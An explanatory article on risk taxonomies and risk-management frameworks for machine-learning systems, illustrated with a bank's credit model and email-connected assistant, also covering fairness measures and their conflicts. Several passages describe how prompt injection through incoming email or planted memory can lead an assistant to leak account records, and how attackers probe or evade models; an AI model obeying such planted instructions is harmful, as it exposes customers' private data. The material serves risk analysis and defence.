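# Risk categories and risk-management frameworks for machine learning systems

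## What a machine-learning system is and what counts as a risk

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan can give the program records of old loans and their outcomes, and the program works out a formula that links the two. That formula, including the numbers in it, is the model. A machine-learning system consists of the model, its data, the software around it and the services it connects to.

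Most official documents use the term artificial intelligence (AI), which is broader than machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". NIST adapted this wording from a 2019 international recommendation and a 2022 technical standard. The definition does not mention text or images, but "such as" allows for other outputs like these.

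Current systems divide mainly into predictive ones, which output a score, a class or a forecast, and generative ones, which produce text, images, code or other content. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on these systems. They judged in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses, but that generative ones were gaining ground.

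Consider a bank that runs one of each. Its credit-scoring model takes in facts about a loan applicant and outputs the probability that the applicant will default. Its customer assistant answers questions in ordinary language. The bank's engineers built the assistant by downloading a language model that another company had released, training it a little further on the bank's own material, and connecting it to account records and email.

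Those connections make the assistant an agent, which is a generative model with tools it can use to act. Suppose a customer asks for last month's statement. The model outputs a short structured request for the record, and ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a second request, to send an email, and the software sends it. The model produces only text, some of which the software turns into actions. NIST's 2025 catalogue gave the security of agents less than a page, but NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition that concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them.

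### From data to a working model

Work on the credit model starts with data collection. The bank gathers its records of past loans, which include what it knew about each borrower at the time (income, existing debts, missed payments) and whether the borrower later defaulted. These records are incomplete because the bank never found out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

Training turns the records into a model. In a simple version, the program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights start at arbitrary values. For each past loan, the program computes a penalty for being wrong, which is −ln p for a borrower who defaulted. The penalty is 2.30 if the model gave that borrower a 10% chance of default, and 0.51 if it gave 60%. The program adjusts every weight slightly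 in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until the total stops falling. Nobody at the bank writes a rule such as "refuse anyone with three missed payments". If the finished model behaves that way, it does so because of its weights. An analyst can still identify such behaviour by reading a dozen weights, but reading billions reveals very little.

Language models are trained in much the same way, on a vastly larger scale. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the penalty is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The company behind the assistant's original model trained it this way on an enormous body of text. The bank then fine-tuned the model, which means it continued the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, in this case several thousand of its old customer-service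 conversations. Fine-tuning shifts the existing weights towards the new task and leaves most of the earlier learning in place. The bank therefore chose only a very small part of the data that shaped its assistant, and it has never seen the rest.

Before launch, staff test the model on examples kept out of training. The choice of measure matters because, if 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but useless. The test examples also come from the same past data as the training examples, so a good result is evidence that the model works for customers who resemble earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence that the model will work in a recession or on people who are trying to fool it.

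Deployment puts the model to use on real decisions. For the credit model, staff pick a cutoff, such as refusing applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 8%. For the assistant, they give the surrounding software credentials for the account database and the mail server. Once the software has this access, a bad answer from the assistant can cause it to move private data.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. NIST lists changing data as one reason AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Data can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", affecting the system in ways that are hard to understand. At the bank, applicants to whom the model gave a 4% chance of default might begin to default at a rate of 7% after interest rates rise. Staff would notice late, because loans take months to default. They would then retrain the model on newer loans,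 but those records would have the same gap, because they cover only people the model approved.

### Risk and its parts

Risk managers distinguish between several words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The worry that someone might use the bank's assistant to get other people's account records illustrates all of them.

A **threat** is a person or event that could harm a system or cause harm through it. Here, the threat is a fraudster who writes to the bank's customer-service address.

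A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat can exploit. The assistant's model receives the bank's instructions and the text of incoming emails as one continuous input and cannot reliably tell them apart. It may therefore follow text in an email that is phrased as an instruction.

**Harm** is the damage that follows. In this case, the fraudster now holds customers' data, and the bank has to compensate those customers. NIST includes harm to individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society and the environment.

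**Risk** combines the likelihood of the harmful event with the size of its consequences. Vassilev and colleagues use the same two parts: how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. If the bank's staff put the chance of such a theft at 4% a year and its cost at $3 million, multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $120,000 a year.

A **control** is a measure that reduces the likelihood or size of a harm. The bank could limit the size by restricting the assistant to one customer's records per conversation. It could also lower the likelihood by requiring an employee to approve any email to an address not on file.

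**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If the chance drops to 1% and the cost to $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and someone at the bank has to decide whether to accept it. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level, saying that it depends too heavily on the particular use.

The arithmetic is useful but can mislead. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $1.2 billion also works out at $120,000 a year, but a small bank would not survive that loss. Some harms are hard to price, such as the harm to a family whom the credit model wrongly refuses. And the 4% is a guess about what a person will choose to do, with far less evidence behind it than a default rate that the bank computed from many thousands of loans.

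### Accidents and attacks

The distinction between accidental failures and deliberate attacks recurs throughout the subject. Without any adversary involved, the credit model can misjudge borrowers because the economy changed, or the assistant can send a statement to the wrong one of two customers with the same name. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks and explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause problems such as inaccuracy.

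An organisation that has to respond to incidents needs a wider view of risk. In May 2026 NIST gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how to handle AI incidents. The resulting report, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Misuse is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. A customer who gets the bank's assistant to draft a convincing scam letter has not broken into anything, and the system has done roughly what its builders designed it to do, but for a purpose they would never have allowed.

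Accidents and attacks can result from the same weakness but require different risk estimates. If one message in a million causes the assistant to reveal a stranger's balance, the bank should expect this about once every hundred days with 10,000 ordinary messages a day. But an attacker who discovers one of those messages can send it repeatedly and succeed close to 100% of the time. Random testing therefore gives a fair estimate of the accident rate but almost no information about the exposure to attack.

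The difficulty of that discovery depends largely on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and weights, and can calculate directly how the output would respond to a small change in any input, using the same kind of calculation that training relies on. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and look at the answers, but can still learn a lot from them. For example, if a model takes 20 numerical inputs and returns an exact score, the attacker can query once for a baseline, then change each input slightly in turn, and after 21 queries have an estimate of how each input affects the score.

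The bank's credit model is hard to probe because applicants learn only whether they got the loan, and every query is a loan application that identifies the applicant. The assistant is more exposed, even though the bank has published nothing about it. Anyone can download the model it was fine-tuned from, look for weaknesses unobserved and with full white-box access, and then try to exploit them in the bank's version. Some attempts will fail because fine-tuning changed the weights, but the attacker loses little by trying.

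An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from their ability to interfere with it, and Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by both. A company that sells data to the bank might be able to alter training records while knowing nothing about the model that will be trained on them.

### The documents that deal with these risks, and their change of name

Several kinds of document can help organisations with this. An attack taxonomy, like the NIST catalogue, sorts the known attacks and gives them consistent names. A ranked list covers the few risks that its compilers consider most pressing. A management framework describes how an organisation should handle risk in general, including who is responsible, what to measure and how to respond. A certifiable standard turns such advice into requirements that an outside auditor can check, so that a company can show its customers a certificate.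 Only a law binds everyone within its scope. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues note that following their guidance provides no legal defence.

American documents use two names for the same subject because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House published the text as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Some citations give the date as 2 October, when the Federal Register printed it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and previously issued documents keep the old term unless amended.

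The order changes the label from AI to SI but keeps the scope of the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That scope may change, because the order also calls for a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one.

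Recent NIST drafts replace "AI" with "SI". The attack catalogue of March 2025 is numbered NIST AI 100-2. The draft of its next edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), has the same title and nearly the same summary, but it is numbered SP 2400-102 and refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems". "Artificial intelligence" is still one of its keywords. NIST (2026) made the same change to the name of its AI Risk Management Framework in the draft of version 2.0, which it released for public comment on 9 December.

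Elsewhere, both terms are in use. In early December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both on several departments' websites, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley Rein warned that federal language could diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes, which would be inconvenient for a bank that has to follow all of them.

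"AI" and "machine learning" remain the clearer terms outside the titles of federal documents. Developers generally use "superintelligence", as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" also covers a credit-scoring formula with a dozen weights.

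## How lists of risks are drawn up and why they differ

A bank that wants to know what could go wrong with its credit model and its customer assistant can start from a published list of risks. These lists range from ten entries to more than 1,700, and a risk at the top of one may be missing from another. They differ mainly because their compilers started from different material. Some used a diagram of a system, while others used research papers, reports of attacks or the votes of practitioners.

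### Taking a system apart

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, drew up its list of risks from a diagram. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues drew a generic system with nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs. They listed what could go wrong at each component, by accident or through an attack, and then did the same for the system as a whole. This produced 78 risks, most of them tied to a particular place in the diagram.

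For the bank's credit model, examining the data components reveals that records are missing for people the bank turned down. Examining the output component reveals a less obvious risk. The model's credit score travels to the loan software in a message, and anyone who can edit that message can get a loan approved without touching the model. The method's main advantage is that it can find weaknesses like this before an attacker does, because a risk can be listed even if nobody has exploited it.

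In 2024 the institute repeated the exercise for large language models and found 81 risks. It placed 23 of them inside the supplier's closed model, which customers cannot inspect. For example, the bank downloaded its assistant's weights but still cannot see how the supplier chose and cleaned the training text. The institute's top concern was "recursive pollution", in which models learn from text written by earlier models and pick up its errors.

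A risk is on this kind of list because a few experienced people thought of it, and the analysis doesn't show how often each risk occurs. The total depends on how finely they divided the risks, so another team with the same diagram might have listed 60 or 100.

### Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants and can do

NIST's catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2, starts from research papers. It arranges the attacks they describe by the kind of learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. As of July 2024, one search had found more than 11,000 papers on attacks since 2021, according to a presentation by Vassilev, the catalogue's lead author.

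Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker may have: making the system unusable, making it give wrong results, getting private information out of it or, with generative systems, getting it to do something its owner forbids. A data supplier who secretly marks some defaulted loans as repaid wants a bank's lending model to give wrong results. This is poisoning, because the attack happens during training and requires control over the training data. A loan applicant who adjusts an application until the finished model accepts it also wants a wrong result, but this is evasion, because the applicant acts after deployment and controls only the input. The distinction is useful because the bank would look for poisoning in its data deliveries and for evasion in its loan applications.

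NIST lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and adds misuse for generative ones. The March 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier. According to Vassilev, this should help companies build products that check compliance, since a product can refer to one attack instead of a whole chapter.

SP 2400-102e2026, the draft successor that focuses on agents, keeps the same axes. Vassilev and colleagues released it on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. Attacks on agents are hard to classify because one attack can pass through several stages. For example, an email might plant an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory that causes it to send out an account record days later. The attacker would then have corrupted stored data, changed the model's behaviour and obtained private information, and the attack could reasonably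 be classified under any of the three.

Research papers are also an uneven guide to what criminals do, because researchers write about attacks that are new and measurable on public data. A dull but reliable attack may be covered in one paper or none.

### Recording attacks that people have carried out

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a more practical catalogue called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting initial access or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. At the end of 2025 ATLAS had 16 tactics and more than 80 techniques, along with several dozen case studies that break real attacks and research demonstrations into steps.

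In one case study, two people in China got past the face-recognition check on a local government's tax system. They bought photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into video, and used modified phones to feed the video to the check in place of the camera's picture. They issued false invoices and collected about $77 million. In ATLAS's terms, getting the phones belongs to the tactic of resource development, and fooling the check is a technique called Evade AI Model. Most of the steps were ordinary fraud, which a list covering only the mathematics of fooling a classifier would leave out.

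MITRE grades each technique by the evidence for it. A technique is feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked against a realistic system (for instance, when a company hired people to attack its own product), and realised if MITRE has a record of somebody using it in a real attack. The bank can use the grades to decide what to look at first, but they don't measure how often an attack occurs, because a single well-documented theft is enough for the top grade.

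MITRE's catalogue can include only attacks that someone noticed and was willing to discuss. If a competitor copied a model without being noticed, the attack would not be listed. The catalogue also excludes accidents, because they have no attacker whose steps MITRE could describe.

### Votes and incident counts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, draws up its list mainly by vote. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that contains large language models, so it applies to the bank's assistant but not to its credit model. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest version, which came out in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to it, gives the new order and the old one. The 2025 positions are in brackets:

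1. Prompt injection (1): text in the input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure (2): private or secret data comes out through the application.
3. Excessive agency (6): the model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires.
4. Supply chain (3): a model, dataset or other part from outside is flawed or tampered with.
5. Data and model poisoning (4): someone corrupts what the model learns from, or the model itself.
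6. Unbounded consumption (10): unlimited use runs up costs, stops the service or lets someone copy the model.
7. Misinformation (9): the model produces false statements that people or other programs believe.
8. Hidden context exposure (7): users get to see instructions and tool descriptions that developers meant to hide. The old name was system prompt leakage.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (8): there are flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model.
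10. Improper output handling (5): other software uses the model's output without checking it.

Earlier editions relied on judgement alone. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its leaders built classifiers to sort the records. About 14% lacked enough detail, which left 6,639. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The leaders kept the incidents' share small because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

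To see the effect of such a weighting, suppose that each of five risks has two scores from 0 to 100, one from a vote and one from incident records, and that the combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 60 | 71.3 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45.0 |
| Supply chain | 50 | 20 | 42.5 |
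| Data and model poisoning | 45 | 10 | 36.3 |

Misinformation ranks last by votes but first by incidents, where prompt injection ranks last. The combined ranking, which gives votes 75% of the weight, moves misinformation up two places from its vote ranking, to third, and puts prompt injection first, barely ahead of disclosure. Disclosure would rank first if votes had 73% of the weight.

The real rankings by votes and by incidents differed in a similar way. According to Invicti, voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if only incidents had counted. The widest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom by votes but near the top by incidents, and which rose two places in the list.

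The published order cannot have come from a weighted average of each risk's positions in the vote and the incidents. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure had the same position in both, presumably second, so its average would be 2 and it would have ranked first. OWASP must therefore have counted how far apart the risks were in the vote or adjusted the result by judgement, so the weights alone do not determine which risk comes first.

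Excessive agency has the firmest support of any entry, since both votes and incidents were consistent with its rise from sixth to third. But positions on the list are relative. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell to tenth because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because handling output had become safer. OWASP even broadened that entry this year.

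Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Several of the project's sponsors also sell security products. People in the security business know the attacks at first hand, but their daily focus on attackers could affect how they rank failures that don't involve an attacker.

### Whether good defences explain the low count

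OWASP's project leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". They argue that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the danger. This is possible. A bank that receives 4,000 malicious emails a month and blocks all but one has one incident to report, but it might have thousands if it stopped blocking them.

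But companies also work hard to keep private data from leaking, and disclosure still ranks high in the incident records, so the explanation needs a reason why defence would keep injections out of the records but not disclosures. It also fits badly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, the low injection count would have to be due to the software around the models, such as a limit on which records an assistant can open, rather than the models' own resistance. Such a limit makes an injection less damaging but doesn't prevent it.

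Labelling could explain at least as much. Prompt injection is a way into a system, and the damage it causes usually belongs under another heading. OWASP's own diagram reflects this. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's guide to the document, describes three rings, with ways in on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle and final impacts at the centre. Suppose an email tricks the bank's assistant into sending a customer's statement to a stranger. Staff will see that data has leaked but may never find the email. They will report a leak, which a program that sorts reports will probably count as disclosure. Vulnerability databases add to the problem because they mostly record flaws in particular products that a supplier can fix, whereas all current language models are open to injection to some degree.

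Two tests could show whether the count of injections is low because defences work or because incidents are labelled as something else. If defences work, organisations with poor ones should suffer far more successful injections than similar organisations with good ones. If labelling is the reason, a careful rereading of the disclosure and excessive-agency cases should find that many began with an injection. A count of public incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it leaves out failed attempts and often the first step of successful ones.

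OWASP also applies its reasoning unevenly. It discounts the incident record when it shows less prompt injection than voters feared, but accepts it when it shows more misinformation than they expected. This approach could keep almost any widely feared risk on the list, even without incidents. Prompt injection probably deserves a high place because researchers keep showing that it works and nobody has a complete fix. That is a better argument than the low incident count, and Invicti goes too far when it concludes from low counts that the defences are working.

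The high count for misinformation has a simpler explanation. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, suggests that voters think mainly of attackers, while many recorded failures involve no attacker. In these cases, the model was wrong and a person or system relied on its output. The project's use of a database of AI harms, in addition to security databases, would have brought in more of them. Mend.io also calls such failures the most expensive, but a count of incidents cannot show that, because it gives a false bug report that wastes an engineer's afternoon the same weight as the theft of a customer database.

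OWASP has also narrowed the list to models that serve as components of an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and keep a memory between sessions. The bank's assistant can send email, so the bank needs both lists.

### Lists that reach beyond security

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, July 2024) covers twelve risks that generative systems create or make worse, including harms unrelated to security breaches. It lists the risks alphabetically and does not rank them. Its recommended actions fit into NIST's general risk-management framework.

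Four concern what the systems can help people make or spread:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- damage to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation

Confabulation is NIST's word for false statements in a model's output that are worded confidently. Human-AI configuration covers people who trust a system too much, become attached to it or avoid it without good reason. Harmful bias and homogenization covers unequal treatment and outputs that become more alike. The other five are data privacy, intellectual property, information security, environmental impacts, and value chain and component integration. The last of these is the use of third-party components that nobody has properly checked.

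To build the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and extracted every risk they found. They recorded whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. They also sorted the risks into seven domains, including discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The first version contained 777 risks from 43 documents, and later updates have brought the total above 1,700.

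Slattery and colleagues also divided the seven domains into 23 narrower categories and found that the average document mentioned only 34% of them. The most complete document mentioned about 70%. Someone who works from a single list is therefore likely to miss most of the categories that other compilers included. Some of the missed categories may not matter much, because the repository counts how often people write about a risk, and authors borrow from one another.

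### What the lists call the same risk

The table compares how the lists handle five subjects. "None" means that a list has no entry of its own for the subject.

| List | Bias | Evasion | Extraction | Attack surface | Third-party risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berryville (2020, 2024) | Black box discrimination | Adversarial examples; prompt manipulation | Model extraction, as a type of attack | None; the component diagram does this job | Transfer learning attack; risks inside the closed model |
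| NIST AI 100-2 | None | Evasion | Model extraction, under privacy attacks | None; covered by the attacker's access | Supply chain attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS | None | Evade AI Model | Extract AI Model | None; covered by the access tactics | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | None; a cause or result of other entries | None; prompt injection is the closest | Part of Unbounded Consumption | None | Supply Chain |
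| NIST AI 600-1 | Harmful Bias and Homogenization | None; falls under Information Security | None; falls under Information Security | Named under Information Security | Value Chain and Component Integration |
| MIT Repository | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Part of security vulnerabilities and attacks | Part of security vulnerabilities and attacks | None | Partly under security vulnerabilities and attacks |

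The NIST attack catalogue and ATLAS omit bias because they describe what attackers do, and a credit model can underrate one group of applicants for years without any attacker. OWASP's list has a similar focus and includes bias only in connection with other risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions biased content as one result of prompt injection and biased data as one cause of misinformation. An SC Media article produced with OWASP adds biased outputs as a possible result of tampering with outside components.

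When a list has a fixed length, different risks may have to share an entry, as model extraction does in OWASP's list. OWASP had a separate entry for model theft but dropped it in the 2025 edition. Copying a model through its answers takes a great many queries, so the list now includes extraction under unbounded consumption, along with runaway bills. This grouping makes some sense for a developer, who might use the same query limit against both, but it is less helpful to a bank whose main worry is that a competitor will copy its model slowly without ever exceeding the limit.

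Hardly any list has an entry for attack surface, because it is a property of a system and the lists mostly contain events or weaknesses. An analyst can still map it by using the Berryville diagram or ATLAS's access tactics to note every point where outside data comes in. Third-party risk appears in almost every list, under several names. NIST's "value chain" covers badly vetted parts in general, including those with a supplier's honest mistakes, while "supply chain attack" in its attack catalogue applies only when someone has tampered with the parts.

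OWASP's 2026 document has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and AI 600-1, and gives the version of each. This saves work for a bank that has to report against several of them, but Berryville's 2020 analysis would be a better starting point for the bank's credit model. Its entry on black box discrimination gives credit scoring as an example of a decision where biased data can lead to unlawful treatment of applicants.

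## Harmful bias

Harmful bias is systematic error or unequal treatment that disadvantages people or groups. For example, a credit model would be biased in this way if it overestimated the risk of lending to one group, leading a bank to turn away reliable borrowers. Statisticians use "bias" more broadly, for any consistent tendency of an estimate to err in one direction. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) explains that some bias in this broader sense is harmless or even necessary.

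### How bias gets into a system

Past decisions are one source of harmful bias. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites US figures for 2023 showing that lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for a common type of home loan but 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. An earlier analysis found that such gaps persisted after accounting for credit score, income, debts and loan size. A model that learns to imitate loan officers will also learn whatever caused the gap. The bank's credit model learns from repayment records instead, which is better, but those records cover only the applicants whom loan officers approved. If the officers lent to people from one district only when the application was exceptionally strong, the records contain little information about how ordinary applicants from there would repay.

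Bias can also arise when a group has few records. Suppose that 400 of the bank's 20,000 past loans went to recent immigrants. Training lowers the total penalty over all the loans, so errors on this 2% hardly affect it. A short credit history may suggest a higher risk of default for most borrowers but only reflect recent arrival for immigrants, and the model will mostly learn the majority's pattern.

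Deleting the ethnicity column doesn't solve the problem of bias, because other inputs that carry information about a person's background, such as postcodes, first names and shopping habits, can stand in for it. Deletion can even make matters worse, since staff then can't compare how the model treats each group.

The choice of target is easier to overlook. The bank wants to know who will fail to repay, but it might record anyone 30 days late as having defaulted. People with irregular pay are often late and still repay in full. If they are concentrated in one group, a model that accurately predicts late payment will overstate that group's risk of not repaying, and testing the model against the same target will not reveal the error.

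Finally, people can introduce bias when they use the output. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct information from elsewhere. The ISO/IEC specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) recommends testing with users for this reason. People can also override a model selectively. If loan officers approve borderline applicants who remind them of themselves but let the model's other refusals stand, they create a disparity that was absent from the model's output, and their decisions shape the next round of training data.

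NIST sorts the sources of bias into three kinds in Special Publication 1270, its 2022 guide to bias in AI. Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups, whether or not anyone intends it. Statistical and computational bias comes from the data and the calculations, for instance when a sample doesn't represent the population (Catenacci, 2022, *NIST Special Publication 1270*). Human bias comes from how people interpret information and fill in what is missing. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* gives the example of officials who let a person's neighbourhood influence how they judge that person.

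The kinds of bias overlap but call for different remedies. More data on immigrants would help with a statistical bias but not with the loan officers' habits. NIST also warns, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Advocates Human-Centric Focus of AI Tech* (2022), that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias". An organisation therefore has to decide how much bias to tolerate, which requires a way to measure it.

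### Three measures of fairness

Let G be an applicant's group, D = 1 if the applicant would default, and R = 1 if the bank refuses the loan. P(R = 1 | G = A) means the probability of refusal for someone in group A. Three common measures compare groups A and B:

- Demographic parity requires equal refusal rates: P(R = 1 | G = A) = P(R = 1 | G = B).
- Equalised odds requires equal refusal rates among people with the same true outcome: P(R = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(R = 1 | D = d, G = B), both for defaulters (d = 1) and for good payers (d = 0).
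- Predictive parity requires that a refusal be equally likely to be right in each group: P(D = 1 | R = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | R = 1, G = B).

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the bank. To test its model, the bank lends to all of them and compares the results with the refusals the model would have made.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Good payers | 500 | 800 |
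| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Good payers refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters refused | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers refused | 20% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

The model satisfies predictive parity and catches defaulters equally well in both groups. But a good payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, so the model fails equalised odds.

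The model also fails demographic parity. Group A's approval rate is 0.625 times group B's, below the four-fifths (0.8) that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. But a perfect model, which refused every defaulter and nobody else, would also approve 500 people in A and 800 in B, so the ratio can't show whether the model makes mistakes. It is still a good reason to ask why half of group A defaults. Perhaps the bank has been charging that group more interest.

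### Why the measures conflict

The bank might hope to fix the false refusals by adjusting the model while keeping everything else in the table the same. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this can't work. If p is the share of a group that defaults, then:

share of good payers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here v is the share of refusals that are correct, and c is the share of defaulters refused. With v and c both at 80%, the product of the last two factors is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in each group. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the model refuses 20% of good payers in group A and 5% in group B. If the groups default at different rates, an imperfect model with equal v and equal c across groups must refuse different shares of their good payers.

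Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, using three conditions. Calibration means that, in each group, a fraction z of the people with a score of z have the predicted outcome. The two balance conditions require defaulters to have the same average score in both groups, and good payers to do so as well. Calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it applies at every score. The bank's model would fail calibration if "refuse" and "approve" were its only two scores, since 20% of the people it approves in group A default, compared with 5% in group B.

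The bank's numbers illustrate the proof. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good payers, and assume each is the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of defaulters, so 500x + 500y = 500 in group A and 200x + 800y = 200 in group B. These simplify to x + y = 1 and x + 4y = 1. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must predict perfectly.

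The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to default at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates. The result holds however the scores are produced, including by a committee of loan officers.

Their proof explained a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists led by Julia Angwin had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Both sides were right, because the groups had different rearrest rates and the tool's predictions were far from perfect.

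Kleinberg and colleagues didn't say which condition to drop. Some would keep calibration, because a lender that applies a single cutoff to calibrated scores treats people with equal risk equally. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended this view in 2021 with a thought experiment. Everyone holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor gives each person that chance as a score. This seems to treat nobody unfairly. But if the people are grouped by room and the coins differ between rooms, the predictor can fail every common measure of group fairness except calibration.

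The other camp would prioritize equal error rates. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2020 that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about people, while fairness concerns how to treat them, and that unequal error rates are a sign of unfair treatment. Good payers in group A have done nothing to deserve being refused four times as often as good payers in the other group, even though the bank's refusals are equally accurate on average.

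A third reply is that the theorems take the default rates as given. If group A's 50% is partly the result of expensive loans or a bad definition of default, the bank should fix those first. Hedden's argument assumes that the chances on the coins are correct, so it is strongest when the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If the bank's default records are sound, there is a good case for calibration, since a score that understates risk leads to loans that people can't repay. The bank should still report the error rates, because they show which people its mistakes harm.

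### Testing language models for bias

A language model's input usually has no field for ethnicity or gender, so testers use pairs of inputs that differ only in a clue to someone's group, such as a name. They count how often the answers differ. Economists had already tested employers this way by sending them matched fictitious applications.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job adverts. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

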